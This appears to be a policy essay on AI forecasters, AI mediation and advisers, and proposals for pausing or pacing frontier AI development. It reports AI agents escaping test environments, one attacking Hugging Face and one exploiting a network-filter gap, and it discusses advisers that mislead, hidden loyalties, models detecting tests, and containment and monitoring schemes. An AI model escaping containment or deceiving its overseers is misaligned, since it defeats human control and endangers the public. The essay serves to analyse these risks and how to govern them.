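A forecaster puts a probability on an event, such as a 30% chance that a war will end by June. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at this. An AI forecaster is usually a leading model with added software that guides it through lengthy research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecaster for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

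The best comparison with people comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, the professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, combined each team's answers into one forecast, and compared how much probability each team had given to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score roughly −20 if they gave the true outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%.

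| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

According to figures in Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. But in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot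 a 15% chance of winning.

A second comparison is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has been extrapolating from them since. The institute concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

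ForecastBench also takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives entrants the market price, so an AI could do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. An AI that trails the market can still be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The Metaculus result is the more convincing one, because people and bots forecast at the same time and the bots had no professional forecasts to copy.

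### Questions without a track record

Most of these questions were about familiar kinds of event and had answers within months. Officials making decisions about superintelligence would need answers to less familiar questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes several such questions on which AI forecasters are weak or untested.

Officials would want conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens first. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs around late 2025, the AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected AIs to improve gradually and thought the best superforecasters were still ahead of them.

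Even an accurate conditional forecast can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and a government would pause AI development in 80% of the dangerous cases but only 20% of the safe ones. Without a pause, the chance of a disaster is 40% if AI is dangerous and 4% if it is safe, and a pause halves both. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of disaster at 16.4% if the government pauses and 11.2% if it doesn't. The pause looks harmful, even though it halves the risk, because the government is more likely to pause when AI is dangerous.

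An AI could avoid this mistake by forecasting the dangerous and safe cases separately, and it could do the same for a thousand combinations of circumstances, more than any human team would have time for. Researchers can hardly check these forecasts, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

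Forecasters have also done poorly on AI progress. Alexander says that the best humans and AIs have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. People who specialise in forecasting AI have done better on its technical progress, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their record on politics and geopolitics is much worse. Whether China would race ahead during an American pause depends on both technical progress and geopolitics, and nobody has a good record of forecasting the two together.

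The weakest step in using an AI forecaster to guide decisions about superintelligence is assuming that its accuracy on ordinary questions will carry over. A good record on elections and car sales doesn't show that a forecaster can predict whether a superintelligence would be misaligned, and nobody could score its answer to that question until it was too late.

Establishing facts about the present is easier for AI. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes a system that would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into claims, predictions and promises, and score them against what happened. A regulator could use such a system to compare an AI company's promises about safety testing with the tests it ran. People could check each entry, and a company that expects the comparison may be more careful about what it promises.

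### Helping people agree

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported the experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the top-ranked draft, and the machine revised it.

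The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups often moved closer to agreement after the discussion. But the human mediators weren't professionals, and the machine didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. The participants also gave up nothing by agreeing, unlike a government that agrees to slow its AI companies.

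Later projects used AI with many more people, or had it do the bargaining. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes in an online consultation. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the results. People could not have discussed nearly as many ideas at a town meeting, but local leaders were not required to act on any of them.

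In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Friendly agents reached agreement more often, while domineering ones were especially good at winning a larger share. AI negotiators can therefore have the same faults as human ones, and a government that wants a deal might do badly with an AI trained mainly to win the larger share.

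AI has an advantage in diplomacy because there are so many possible deals. If a treaty covers 12 issues with four options for each, nearly 17 million packages are possible. Diplomats would look at a few dozen, but Forethought suggests that AI could search a very large range and estimate what each coalition would accept. An AI could also act as a confidential go-between, like the AI treaty inspectors. If one government would accept a pause of no more than nine months and the other insisted on at least six, the AI could tell both that a deal was possible without revealing either limit.

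AI can find a deal that both governments prefer to a race only if such a deal exists. There may be none if one government is confident of winning the race and thinks its victory would be permanent. Even willing negotiators have to get the agreement approved at home, and in the United States a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present. AI-assisted negotiation is most likely to fail because the parties are unwilling to accept or keep a deal, and low-stakes experiments barely test that willingness.

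### Regulators, auditors and courts

A regulator overseeing an automated AI company would have far too much to read. If the company's AI workers wrote 10,000 research reports a day, and the regulator had 50 experts who could each read ten, the experts would cover 5% of the reports. An AI auditor could read them all and pass the 500 most worrying to the experts. Forethought also proposes independent auditing systems that would process an institution's confidential records and produce a publishable report, so that the public could hold the institution to account without seeing its legitimate secrets.

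Most evidence from government concerns simpler work. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. That is encouraging for audits in which a person can confirm each case, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could recognise a dangerous experiment that its designers had described as safety research.

Automation can also spread an official mistake quickly. From 2015 Australia's government ran a debt-collection scheme, later known as Robodebt, that estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual ones. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The software did a simple calculation and used no AI. A better model would not have helped officials, because they had received legal advice before the scheme began that averaging incomes this way didn't comply with the law.

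Courts are slower still. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. AI could have drafted the documents in days, but much of the remaining time went on investigation, negotiation and appeals that give each side a chance to answer. A company could build a superintelligence long before such a case ended. Enforcement most lacks the legal power to act in time, so a regulator would need the authority to stop a training run before arguing about it in court. Legislators could grant that authority now, without help from AI.

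### When an adviser is persuasive or wrong

People will use AI advice only if it convinces them, and AI can be very convincing. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

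An AI with good evidence about a dangerous project might therefore get attention where human experts had failed, but so might an AI without good evidence. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The fact that an AI convinced an official is therefore weak evidence that it was right.

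A chatbot that pushes an opinion secretly seems to have much less effect than one that argues openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view whenever a certain economic policy came up. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. This is reassuring about slightly biased everyday assistants, but less so about official advisers, because a minister who asks an AI whether to sign a treaty is inviting it to make a case and may believe that it is neutral.

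AI also makes plain mistakes. In November 2026, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote in the US midterm elections were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

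These questions had known answers, and companies had strong reasons to get them right. AI could by then roughly match professional forecasters, so an AI that is good at predicting an election evidently won't always answer correctly when asked how to vote in it. An institution would have to decide task by task whether to trust an AI.

### Plan A's source of political will

Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, requires politicians to hold AI at about the level of top human experts for years, pay every citizen a share of the new wealth, and confine the most dangerous new industries to special zones. Astral Codex Ten asks where the political will would come from. The proposed answer is AI superforecasters and similar advisers that voters, politicians and journalists would all consult. The hope behind Plan A is that trusted AIs could say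 convincingly that the recommended policies would go well and the alternatives would go badly.

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two governments make their agreement in 2029, before the AIs that do most of the advising exist. This limits how much AI advice can explain the agreement. America chooses to make it because Plan A stipulates that America behaves wisely. The advisers could help keep an agreement going, but the scenario doesn't show them producing one.

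By mid-2026, some AI forecasters were good enough to consult. Alexander supports a treaty between the United States and China that would slow AI and be enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander asked two of the forecasters how likely such a treaty was, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at, but admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to listen to AI.

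Alexander may well be right, given how badly forecasters have done on AI progress. But any politician could say the same about an unwelcome forecast, and the claim would often be just as hard to refute.

A low forecast for a treaty isn't necessarily a reason to give up on it. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of human extinction from 30% to 20%, and a campaign could raise the chance of getting one from 2% to 4%. The campaign would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but with eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 16 million lives on average. Leaders would learn more by asking how much their proposal would change the odds than by asking whether a treaty will happen, but AI forecasters are largely untested on such causal questions.

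Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes a more general version of Plan A's argument. Trustworthy AI advisers that could rely on one another's reasoning would advise leaders to avoid an intelligence explosion if it was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around that advice. This follows fairly easily if the advisers are right and rival governments trust them, but meeting those conditions is most of the difficulty.

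Alexander is pessimistic about the public's response. People with excellent AI on their phones still repeat claims that a quick check with it would refute. People may gradually come to rely on AI's judgement after it makes a series of very good calls, but Alexander expects that to take many years, and a safe early period may be over by then. AI advisers could plausibly help governments that already wanted to cooperate, but relying on them as the main source of political will is one of the weakest parts of Plan A.

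### Leaders who already know

In the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin received dozens of warnings from spies, diplomats and foreign governments. He treated many of them as British attempts to provoke a war, and more accurate intelligence would have faced the same suspicion.

Every tool described so far depends on people to judge the evidence and act on it. If inspectors find computing time that nobody can explain, somebody has to decide whether it is a clerical error or a secret project. If a company submits an argument that its new AI is safe, somebody has to decide whether the argument is sound. When the evidence is ambiguous, people can believe what suits them. Plan A's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, and officials who approve unsafe systems because they want to have succeeded.

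AI could make the evidence less ambiguous, and institutions could make it riskier for ministers to ignore. A law might require ministers to publish the forecasts they received and give written reasons for departing from them. If AI advice proved reliable over time, people might come to see ignoring it as negligence, much as they do when a company's directors ignore its auditors.

A stronger version would settle the response in advance. For example, a legislature could decide that training must stop if two of three named AI forecasters put the chance of losing control of an AI above 5%, and may resume only after a vote. Leaders would have less opportunity to dismiss the warning. But they would be handing some of their authority to AI, and the company training the AI would have a strong reason to influence the forecasters or the wording of the question.

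### Who gets the best advice

An AI that improves a government's judgement can also strengthen the hold of whoever runs the government. An AI forecaster might give a president accurate answers about whether a treaty would survive the next election, but also about which judges were likely to rule against the government and which protests could be stopped early. The danger is greatest if only the president's office can use the forecaster, because the legislature, courts and opposition would be planning with worse information. This would happen at a time when AI may already be making governments less dependent on their citizens.

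AI companies are likely to have the best tools first. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* predicts that when transformative AI arrives, leading AI companies and governments will have a big advantage in building AI advisers, because they have access to the best models and algorithms. But governments may lag behind the leading companies, which have stronger models that they haven't released. A government department may also spend months approving software that a company's staff start using the day it is ready.

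If a regulator's AI is six months behind an AI company's, the company can use its better model to find gaps in the rules, prepare legal arguments and predict what inspectors will ask. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain over consumer goods on behalf of buyers and sellers, and the stronger models got better deals. A regulator negotiating safety conditions with an AI company could likewise get worse terms without knowing it.

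The AI Futures Project considers a more extreme case, in which a company aligns its superintelligence but a very small group controls the world's only such AIs for some months and might choose among options that amount to taking over the world. Good institutional advice wouldn't help much if the same group controlled the adviser.

The adviser could also have aims of its own. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a power-seeking AI could mislead people where they cannot check its answers. Another AI could check the answers, but people would then have to decide whether to trust that AI.

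### Several advisers, and tests they can't prepare for

Consulting several independent providers, the usual suggestion, works only if they are in fact independent, and many AI forecasters are different software built around the same few models. Adding more forecasters can also make the results worse. In the summer 2026 tournament, Metaculus's team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A legislature would do better with a handful of strong forecasters based on different companies' models, including at least one that the executive doesn't choose or pay for.

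Public tests could catch ordinary bias. A tester might ask whether the United States would cheat on an agreement with another country, then swap the two countries' names and circumstances and see whether the answer changed. Track records can also reveal poor forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and 20 of them happen, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about one time in 500. But a forecaster that misleads people only about its maker's next model could pass thousands of such tests, because that question might come up only once.

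Testers would have to look for that kind of dishonesty directly. In *Concrete projects*, Forethought proposes an independent organisation that would test AIs' honesty in realistic conditions, including long conversations with real people, and compare their behaviour with their developers' published standards. It also proposes audits for sabotage and for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to favour a particular person or group. Like other tests, these would be less reliable if models could tell they were being tested.

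Unequal access is easier to fix, at least in principle. A law could require a company to give regulators, legislators and courts access to each model on the same day its researchers get it, on computers the company can't monitor. Otherwise the company could read a regulator's questions and learn what the regulator was worried about. Forethought suggests that people who want AI for strategic research should secure computing power and priority access to future models before they need them, and public institutions could do the same.

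Institutions also have a reason to choose their AI advisers early, because a party is unlikely to accept a forecaster as a neutral judge once it knows the forecaster will contradict it. Rival parties or governments are most likely to agree on a set of AI advisers and tests before any of them can tell whose plans the answers will upset.

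## Deliberate pacing: slowing down, and what to do with the time

Vaccine factories, network taps and trusted advisers all take time to set up, and people may have only a year or so to do it with early AI's help. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing, capping or pausing growth in AI capability, could give people more time.

Pacing also protects people directly by delaying AI that could hurt them. But when the delay ends, they face the same danger as before unless they have used the time to make AI safer or the world harder to attack.

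How much work can be done during a pause depends on when it comes. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and protections today, and a company later puts 10,000 of its 100,000 AI workers on the same problems. A month's pause then would yield ten times as much work as a month's pause now. The later pause would also be riskier, because AI that can do so much useful work is closer to being able to take over. Much of the disagreement about pacing is about how long to wait before pausing.

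### Ways to slow down

A developer can slow down without asking anyone. If it is ahead, it can work on safety instead of a stronger model until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But Cotra expects the leading companies to have a lead of about one month, so this would give them only about a month for safety work. A developer can also drop out of the race. It could then put most of its effort into safety research and publish the results, but the developers still racing would be about as dangerous as before.

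Governments can make every company in a country slow down together. Carlsmith would require a company to submit a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that its next step is safe, and would make it illegal to go ahead until a neutral body had certified the case. Nuclear power and commercial aviation are already regulated in a similar way. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this kind of regulation, partly because companies could keep their secrets and go on competing. But the regulation does nothing about foreign developers, and fear of foreign competition makes it harder to pass.

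Under an international cap, participating countries would all keep to a limit, such as a maximum amount of compute for one training run, which they could raise as safety improved. A full halt would stop all advances, though people could keep using existing AI.

Carlsmith would prefer restraints at every new level of AI, and a realistic way for developers to show that they have met the standard for the next level. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, after which the race resumes unchanged.

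### Whether a rival will wait

Rival governments are the hardest to slow down, but Carlsmith's example of two countries suggests that a government won't always race regardless of what its rival does. Country A expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does, because it thinks it would be more careful than its rival. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%.

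To compare A's options, suppose that A values a world order it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.7, one its rival leads at 0.4, and extinction at 0. If both wait, A can expect 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. If only A rushes, it can expect 0.5 × 1, or 0.50. If only the rival rushes, A can expect 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If both rush and each has an even chance of winning, A can expect the average of 0.50 and 0.16, or 0.33. The table gives these results and adds two countries that think the danger is smaller.

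| Extinction risk if A or its rival builds first | Both wait | Only A rushes | Both rush | Only the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 60% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 20% or 30% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| None, even in a race | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With Carlsmith's numbers, A should do whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, A gets 0.63 by waiting and 0.50 by rushing. If the rival rushes, A gets 0.16 by waiting and 0.33 by rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. On these values, A has good reason to keep a promise to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to wait too. Verification helps by raising that confidence. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst about a rival can be self-fulfilling, because the rival may rush in response.

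A country that puts the risks at 20% and 30% faces a prisoner's dilemma instead. It does better by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both waited. Such a country might sign an agreement but would break it unless somebody could catch and punish it. The game changes when A puts the risk of building first at 37%, because rushing alone is then worth 0.63, the same as waiting together.

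If A sees no danger, it has no reason even to sign. It gets 0.70 whether both wait or both race, and it would prefer to race if it wanted the benefits of superintelligence sooner. Its rival may take the danger seriously, but once the rival knows that A will rush, it gets 0.33 by rushing and 0.16 by waiting, so it rushes too. One country that doubts the danger can therefore start a race that the other thinks will probably kill everyone.

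President Trump told reporters after the September 2026 summit with President Xi that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The game can also favour waiting more strongly than a stag hunt does. Suppose that both countries would finish their superintelligences if they raced, and that each project might cause extinction independently of the other. Humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving both (0.5 × 0.4). If the two countries were then equally likely to end up in charge, a race would be worth 0.14 to A, slightly less than the 0.16 from letting its rival rush alone. A would do better to wait whatever its rival did.

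These examples show that a government's beliefs about the risk can matter as much as its hostility to its rival. Evidence that changed those beliefs could turn an agreement that needs constant enforcement into one that both sides want to keep. The examples don't show which game the United States and China are in, because the values are invented and each country assumes it is the more careful one, which can't be true of both.

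### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

A country that can't get an agreement could threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to seize a decisive lead would expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then escalate to overt attacks on power stations or data centres. To make war less likely, states would explain in advance what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities.

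In the two-country game, sabotage gives A a third option when its rival rushes. Suppose A can stop the rival's project 80% of the time and return both countries to waiting. With the numbers in the table's top row, A's expected payoff is then 0.54, compared with 0.33 if it joins the race. A rival that foresees this has less reason to rush. But an expected loss of about 0.2 from war would cancel A's advantage, and attacking another great power's most valuable project could easily start a war.

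Carlsmith finds it appealing that this kind of deterrence could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty, but thinks it looks dangerously unstable because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. It also conflicts with using early AI to secure data centres. Security good enough to keep out every thief and rogue AI would probably keep out foreign saboteurs too. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, which wouldn't work against a project they hadn't found.

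Plan A combines sabotage with an agreement. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* calls this a version of the same deterrence. It should be more stable, because both countries would have agreed to be vulnerable and would have inspectors in place to say whether an attack was justified.

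### Stopping now, later or gradually

Under Cotra's plan, AI labour would shift gradually towards safety and other protections. Capability would keep growing, but slowly enough that going from automated AI research to superintelligence might take 10 to 20 years. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was following such a plan.

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, sets a firmer limit. In it, the American and Chinese governments pause software progress from around 2030, soon after making their deal, while companies keep adding chips. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together, and everyone in the world can use the results. In the mid-2030s, development stops at about the level of top human geniuses. Vast numbers of these AIs then spend years working on alignment and most of the world's other problems.

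Astral Codex Ten explains that people wouldn't have to trust these AIs completely, because safety would rest mainly on keeping them inside guarded data centres. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything these AIs did. People would also test the defences constantly and be ready to bargain with any AI that got out. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the scenario stops at a capability level where they might work.

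Around 2040 in this scenario, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while politicians still decide ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says that people should be willing to wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe. 80,000 Hours adds that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

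Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that its proposal will happen, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who presented it for 80,000 Hours.

MIRI would stop much sooner. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute as the ban would allow. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored building. A group just under that size would have to run constantly for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but people could still use existing AI that was safe.

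| Proposal | When it begins | What stops | What continues | Who does the work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's redirection | As AI takes over AI research | Nothing outright | Slower growth in capability | AI workers, with a rising share on safety |
| Plan A | About 2030 | AI above a rising ceiling, then above top-human level until about 2040 | Chip production and very fast economic growth | AI at about the level of top human experts |
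| MIRI's treaty | As soon as governments agree | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Use of existing AI | People, helped by existing AI |

The choice between Plan A and MIRI's treaty depends mainly on whether people could safely contain AI at the level of top experts. If they could, Plan A would get far more protective work done, because it would have the early transformative AI that the treaty prevents anyone from building. If they couldn't, Plan A would keep billions of dangerous AIs running for years, and one bad failure might be catastrophic.

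An early halt at the end of 2026 would have meant giving up less useful work than one a year earlier. AI was already finding serious software flaws much faster than people could fix them, so defenders would have had plenty to do with existing AI. They could have spent the halt installing patches, storing masks and building verification equipment, none of which needed a stronger model. But they would have lacked the AI expert labour that Plan A relies on for alignment research.

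Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI propose using the time instead to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it is done by changing people's brains, since researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. A faster way might be to copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person does. Carlsmith thinks this technology is still far off, though advanced AI could speed it up, and he cites one estimate that fewer than 500 people were working directly on it. In a reply, the AI Futures Project points out that more intelligent people might simply build superintelligence faster.

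A halt may also be hard to sustain. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, explains that Plan A argues a permanent halt probably wouldn't work, because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and couldn't stop every secret project. Carlsmith similarly thinks caps on compute could hold for at least a few years but perhaps not for decades, though he adds that the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research. The AI Futures Project nonetheless treats a full halt as a serious option and says it might even be better than Plan A.

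All three proposals need somebody to decide when it is safe to go on. One critic of the AI Futures Project complains that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because if American experts think the ceiling can rise and Chinese experts disagree, a treaty that doesn't specify whose judgment prevails could fail at the first difficult choice.

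### OpenAI stops twice

In 2026 OpenAI briefly tried some of this on its own. In July its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 7 August, the company also thought its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company responded.

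OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other experiments with Astra also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

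OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments from the internet and widen its monitoring. Detectors now examined a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produced, and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

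About a month later, on 20 September, another model got out. It was an agent training on a search task, and it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. The newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

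OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume after checking that the gap was closed and testing the system again. ChatGPT and the service it sells to other companies kept running. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though OpenAI announced the wider stop only on 25 September.

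By November, OpenAI was training its strongest models without live internet access and using teams of AI models to try to break out. If a model reached the internet, the work would pause automatically. A central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output would also stop if that system failed. OpenAI had begun to require a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run.

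These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work for a couple of weeks, change its systems and start again. They also show that one pause may not be enough, since the second escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks on preventing escapes. The monitoring worked better than the barrier. OpenAI seems to have learned that it may need more than one pause, because it has said it expects to pause again.

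But both times, OpenAI stopped under fairly easy conditions. Its models had done something visibly wrong, engineers could find and repair the fault, and there was a clear test for when to resume. None of this would be true if OpenAI had only a sign that a model's aims were subtly bad. Customers could still use its products during the pauses, so it did not have to give up its income. Together the pauses lasted at most about 25 days, and by December its GPT-6.2 Astra was still among the strongest public models. No outside inspectors confirmed that OpenAI had stopped the work it said it had, and nobody has seen what it would do if it needed to stop for a year while a rival overtook it.

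By then, people at several companies wanted to be able to slow down together. A letter supporting this drew 1,095 signatures, from about 4% of the staff at the companies concerned and a higher share of their best-known people (thezvi, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

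On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this delay was not a response to a particular security incident. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build later ones. If a new model came every three months, that wait would slow the cycle by about 15%.

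The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted AI companies to agree on those limits and require safeguards before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but its ceiling is above human level, where Plan A's methods of control would no longer work. Companies still had no shared limit or anyone to enforce one.

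### What delay costs

The simplest downside of slowing down is that people wait longer for the benefits. A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases, and about 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 argument by Bostrom that, if only the interests of people alive today count, even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most. On this argument, the limit holds even if the risk of superintelligence killing everyone starts at 99%, because the right length depends on how quickly waiting reduces that risk.

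Waiting is worthwhile, roughly, as long as each year of delay lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than the share of people who die of other causes that year, which is about 0.75%. Suppose the risk starts at 30% and halves with every three years of delay. The first year lowers it by about six percentage points, much more than 0.75. After about nine years, another year's delay would lower it by less than 0.75 points, and people who cared only about those now alive should go ahead.

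Someone who cared mainly about humanity's long-term survival would compare the fall with the yearly risk of a catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war. Carlsmith puts this risk at 0.1%, which would justify waiting about eighteen years in the same example. If AI made engineered diseases easier to create during the delay, the yearly risk would rise and the best delay would be shorter. Biological defences would have the opposite effect, so building such protections during a pause also helps to justify a longer one.

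People could still benefit from safe AI during a slowdown. In Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year while superintelligence is delayed, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Delaying superintelligence does much less harm if AI at the level of top experts can cure most diseases. Otherwise the harm may be large, and advocates of pacing should admit it.

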